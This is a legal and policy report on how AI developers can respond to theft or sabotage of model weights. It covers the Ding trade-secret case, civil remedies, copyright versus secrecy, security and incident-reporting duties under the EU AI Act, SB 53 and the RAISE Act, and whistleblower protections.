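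His lawyers argued that the documents weren't trade secrets and that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*). On 29 January 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him of seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage (Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026)). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026) suggested that the case could be a model for others, but noted that such prosecutions often fail on the question of intent.

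In June Judge Vince Chhabria refused former Google engineer Ding a new trial but postponed his decision on whether prosecutors had proved an intention to benefit the Chinese government (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). The government argued that Ding committed theft when he uploaded the files, which he had finished doing by April 2023. But its best evidence that he wanted to help China came from that autumn, when he was courting government bodies and applying for a state-sponsored talent programme. Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer Ding's earlier intent from this evidence. Prosecutors replied that he had conceived the whole plan by May 2022 and that the December downloads were part of the same continuing crime. But Courthouse News reports that they hadn't told the jury the downloads were themselves thefts.

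On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft convictions. He noted that no evidence at trial connected any of Ding's colleagues in China with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a Chinese company is not the Chinese state. The difficulty of proving a link to a foreign government may be one reason prosecutors charged Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder, only with intercepting conversations.

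Prosecutors wanted 70 months in prison, while Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The judge told the court that Ding had made a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint. In his August ruling he had found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile unless the August one was mainly about Ding's plans for using the files.

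The sentence being one day short of a year may matter because Ding is a permanent resident of the United States, not a citizen, and his lawyers said he could face removal. Under immigration law, a theft offence with a sentence of at least a year generally counts as an aggravated felony, which makes deportation much harder to avoid. Press reports of the hearing don't give this as Chhabria's reason.

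Reports also differ on the fine. Mint, relying on the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, and Business Today both give $25,000. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500, as does Soha's Vietnamese report, *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. None of them quotes the written judgment, which would settle the question. Miller's figure is slightly more credible because a specialist legal news service published it on the day of the hearing. Most of the reports put Ding's restitution at about $189,000.

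The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). If the department wins, the appeals court can restore the jury's verdict without a new trial, because Chhabria acquitted Ding on those counts after the jury had convicted him. Ding is appealing his conviction, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

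### Suing a thief or a saboteur

A developer can sue whether or not prosecutors bring a case, and has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, it can recover its own losses and any further gains the thief made, or a reasonable fee for the use of the secret. If the theft was wilful and malicious, a court can add up to twice that amount. A developer that proved losses of $10 million could therefore receive up to $30 million, if the defendant could pay it.

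An injunction is often more useful than damages because it can stop a rival from using the trade secret. In September 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, from working on generative AI for a competitor after xAI accused him of taking secrets about Grok. An early order like this keeps the situation unchanged until the court has heard the evidence, and doesn't establish that the person used any secrets. In extreme cases, a US judge can also order marshals to seize a computer before its owner learns of the lawsuit.

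Contract claims are simpler because the developer has to prove only that the employee broke a promise, not that a file was secret. ByteDance's award against Tian, for example, was for breach of contract. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so it is little help against a stranger who receives the stolen file. The developer can sue that stranger under trade-secret law if the stranger knew or should have known where the file came from.

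The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim of deletion or tampering sue for the costs of investigation, data restoration and interrupted service if losses total at least $5,000. This remedy suits a sabotaged training run better than a stolen model, because the stolen model's owner may have nothing to repair.

### Why secrecy protects weights better than copyright

A trade secret is information that is valuable because other people don't know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. Unreleased weights easily fit this definition. They qualify no matter who or what produced them, and the owner doesn't have to register or publicly describe them. European, British and Chinese law use similar tests.

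Copyright protects creative expression by human authors. Engineers choose a model's architecture and data, but an automated procedure sets the billions of numbers that make up its weights. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court ruled that hard work alone doesn't create copyright. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed that copyright requires a human author. A developer could argue that its engineers' choices shaped the weights creatively, but no US court is known to have accepted this. Copyright more clearly covers the code that runs the model, because people have traditionally written it and copyright has long applied to software.

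Copyright, if it applies to model weights, would survive their publication. Meta relied on it in 2023 when it asked websites to remove tools for downloading the leaked LLaMA weights, but nobody tested the claim in court. Trade-secret protection can vanish once enough people have the file, so a developer may lose it after a leak, when it most needs to stop further copying.

Poor security can defeat a trade-secret claim even against a person who clearly took the information. In *Yellowfin Yachts v. Barker Boatworks* (2018), a boat builder lost its trade-secret claim against a former executive over customer records because it had let him keep them on his own phone and laptop even though he had never signed a confidentiality agreement. An AI company that let researchers carry unencrypted weights on personal laptops would give a defendant the same argument.

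The measures protecting a trade secret only have to be reasonable, and a successful theft doesn't prove that they weren't. In a 1970 case, photographers hired by an unknown rival flew over a chemical plant that DuPont was building in Texas. The court said DuPont didn't have to put a roof over the building site. Courts are likely to expect more protection for a leading model as more companies adopt two-person authorisation and limits on outgoing data. A developer that decided against both might have to explain why.

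Trade-secret law permits reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. A company that distils a model through its public service may therefore break the terms of use without stealing a trade secret. Whether it stole one is less clear if it used false identities, because the law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain information.

### Duties to protect models and report incidents

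Until recently, developers decided for themselves how well to protect their model weights. Three laws now cover the largest developers, although New York's has not yet taken effect.

| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Training computation above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties limited to companies with revenue over $500 million | Close to California's after amendments in 2026 |
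| Date | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Security | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | Published practices for securing unreleased weights | Published practices, as in California |
| Reporting deadline | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 to 15 days for other serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
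| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The law presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, about half of what outside researchers estimate was used to train GPT-4.

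The Act gives little detail on what counts as adequate security, but the code of practice, published in July 2025, adds some. A company that signs the code must state which attackers its security should stop, including insiders, and put suitable defences in place. The company is exempt from the security commitment for any model less capable than one the public can already download. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with Article 55. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

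California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", which covers tampering as well as theft. But the law doesn't set a minimum standard, so a company complies if it publishes modest security plans and carries them out.

California's SB 53 requires a company to report unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or theft, only if it results in death or bodily injury. This is a large gap, because a foreign agency could copy a leading model without triggering the duty. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, such as death or damage to critical infrastructure. The Act's code of practice goes further and lists theft of weights among the cybersecurity breaches that signatories must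 report within five days. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered theft of weights that increased the risk of serious harm, but later amendments brought the law closer to SB 53.

Investors may learn of a theft before safety officials do. US stock-market rules require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Privately owned companies don't have this duty.

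None of the three laws is known to have led to a penalty. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework. Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53. The Commission could not fine developers under Article 55 until August.

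### Whistleblowing and leaking

An employee who sees model weights stored on an unprotected server can report it without breaking trade-secret law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover giving the secret to a journalist, posting it online, or breaking into a system to obtain the evidence.

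SB 53 adds protection against retaliation, but only for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. SB 53 probably wouldn't protect a contractor or a data-centre technician who noticed the unprotected server. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government, but it may not cover reports of lax security, which isn't always illegal.

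Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in 2024 shows how hard it can be to establish why a company dismissed an employee who had raised security concerns. He had sent the board a memo warning that the company's defences against foreign theft were badly inadequate, and he says OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that raising security concerns had led to his departure. Its stated reason was a leak, which he describes as sharing a harmless planning document with outside researchers. Outsiders can't tell which reason was decisive without the company's records. SB 53 didn't exist at the time.

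The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, can protect an employee who publicly discloses a breach if earlier reports brought no adequate response, or if the employee reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger. The employee must also have had reasonable grounds to think that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Publishing model weights would rarely meet that test, because describing a security flaw reveals the problem without giving everyone the model. An employee who leaks a model because they sincerely think AI should be free, or should be stopped, is still a thief under trade-secret law.

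### What prosecution and damages can't do

Google's records of Ding's activity didn't stop him, but they gave investigators the evidence to charge him, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. With less complete records, a prosecutor may struggle to prove that an employee was the person using their account. In a criminal trial, a realistic possibility that someone else had the password is enough for an acquittal. A civil court could still find against the same employee, because the standard of proof is lower.

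Prosecutors often cannot bring suspects abroad to trial. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and Chinese law bars the extradition of Chinese citizens. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes an earlier prosecution over stolen methods for making a white pigment. A court sentenced Walter Liew, who was in California, to 15 years in prison. The Chinese companies in the Pangang Group, charged in 2012, spent years disputing whether prosecutors had properly served them with a summons, and the Justice Department eventually dropped the case against them permanently.

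Civil suits can sometimes achieve more than criminal prosecutions. Motorola sued the Chinese radio maker Hytera in Chicago, and in 2020 a jury awarded it $765 million, which a judge later reduced. An appeals court allowed trade-secret damages for Hytera's sales around the world because Hytera had marketed the products at American trade shows. But a judgment like this is most useful against a company with customers or property in the United States, and an intelligence agency has neither.

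The government can also impose sanctions, which don't require it to persuade a jury. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related firms under a trade-secrets law of early 2023. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) describes this as only the second use of the law and suggests that victims could press for sanctions against companies that are difficult to sue. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan and says it received no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Ding's lawyers had already described Zhisuan as defunct, so the sanctions can do it little harm, and the main burden falls on MiraclePlus, which hasn't had a trial.

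Courts also struggle to value stolen AI secrets, which matters because federal guidelines recommend longer sentences for larger losses. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had suffered no actual loss, and pointed to Chhabria's finding that Ding had never built a product from the documents (MLex). In earlier cases, Anthony Levandowski received 18 months for taking a secret from Google's self-driving car project (U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*), and Chenguang Gong received 46 months for taking secret military sensor technology, although his restitution was only $77,408 (U.S. Department of Justice).

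The court ordered Levandowski to pay about $756,000 in restitution. Uber had earlier settled a civil case over the same project by giving Waymo, Google's sister company, shares worth about $245 million. The two sums are not directly comparable because restitution repays certain proven costs, while a settlement reflects what both sides fear losing at trial.

A stolen model would be harder to value than either. If it cost $200 million to train, the developer hasn't lost that money, because it still has the model. If customers move to a cheap service running the copy and the developer loses 2 per cent of $5 billion in annual revenue, the damage is $100 million a year. But the developer would have to prove that the customers left because of the theft, when rivals were probably releasing better models in the same months.

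Damages and prison sentences cannot retrieve a copied file. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), film and electronics companies tried to stop a man from posting a program that unlocked DVDs. A California appeals court overturned the order against him because the program had already spread so widely that it was probably no longer a secret. A court could punish whoever leaked a model's weights, but people who later downloaded them from a file-sharing network could likewise argue that the weights were no longer secret.
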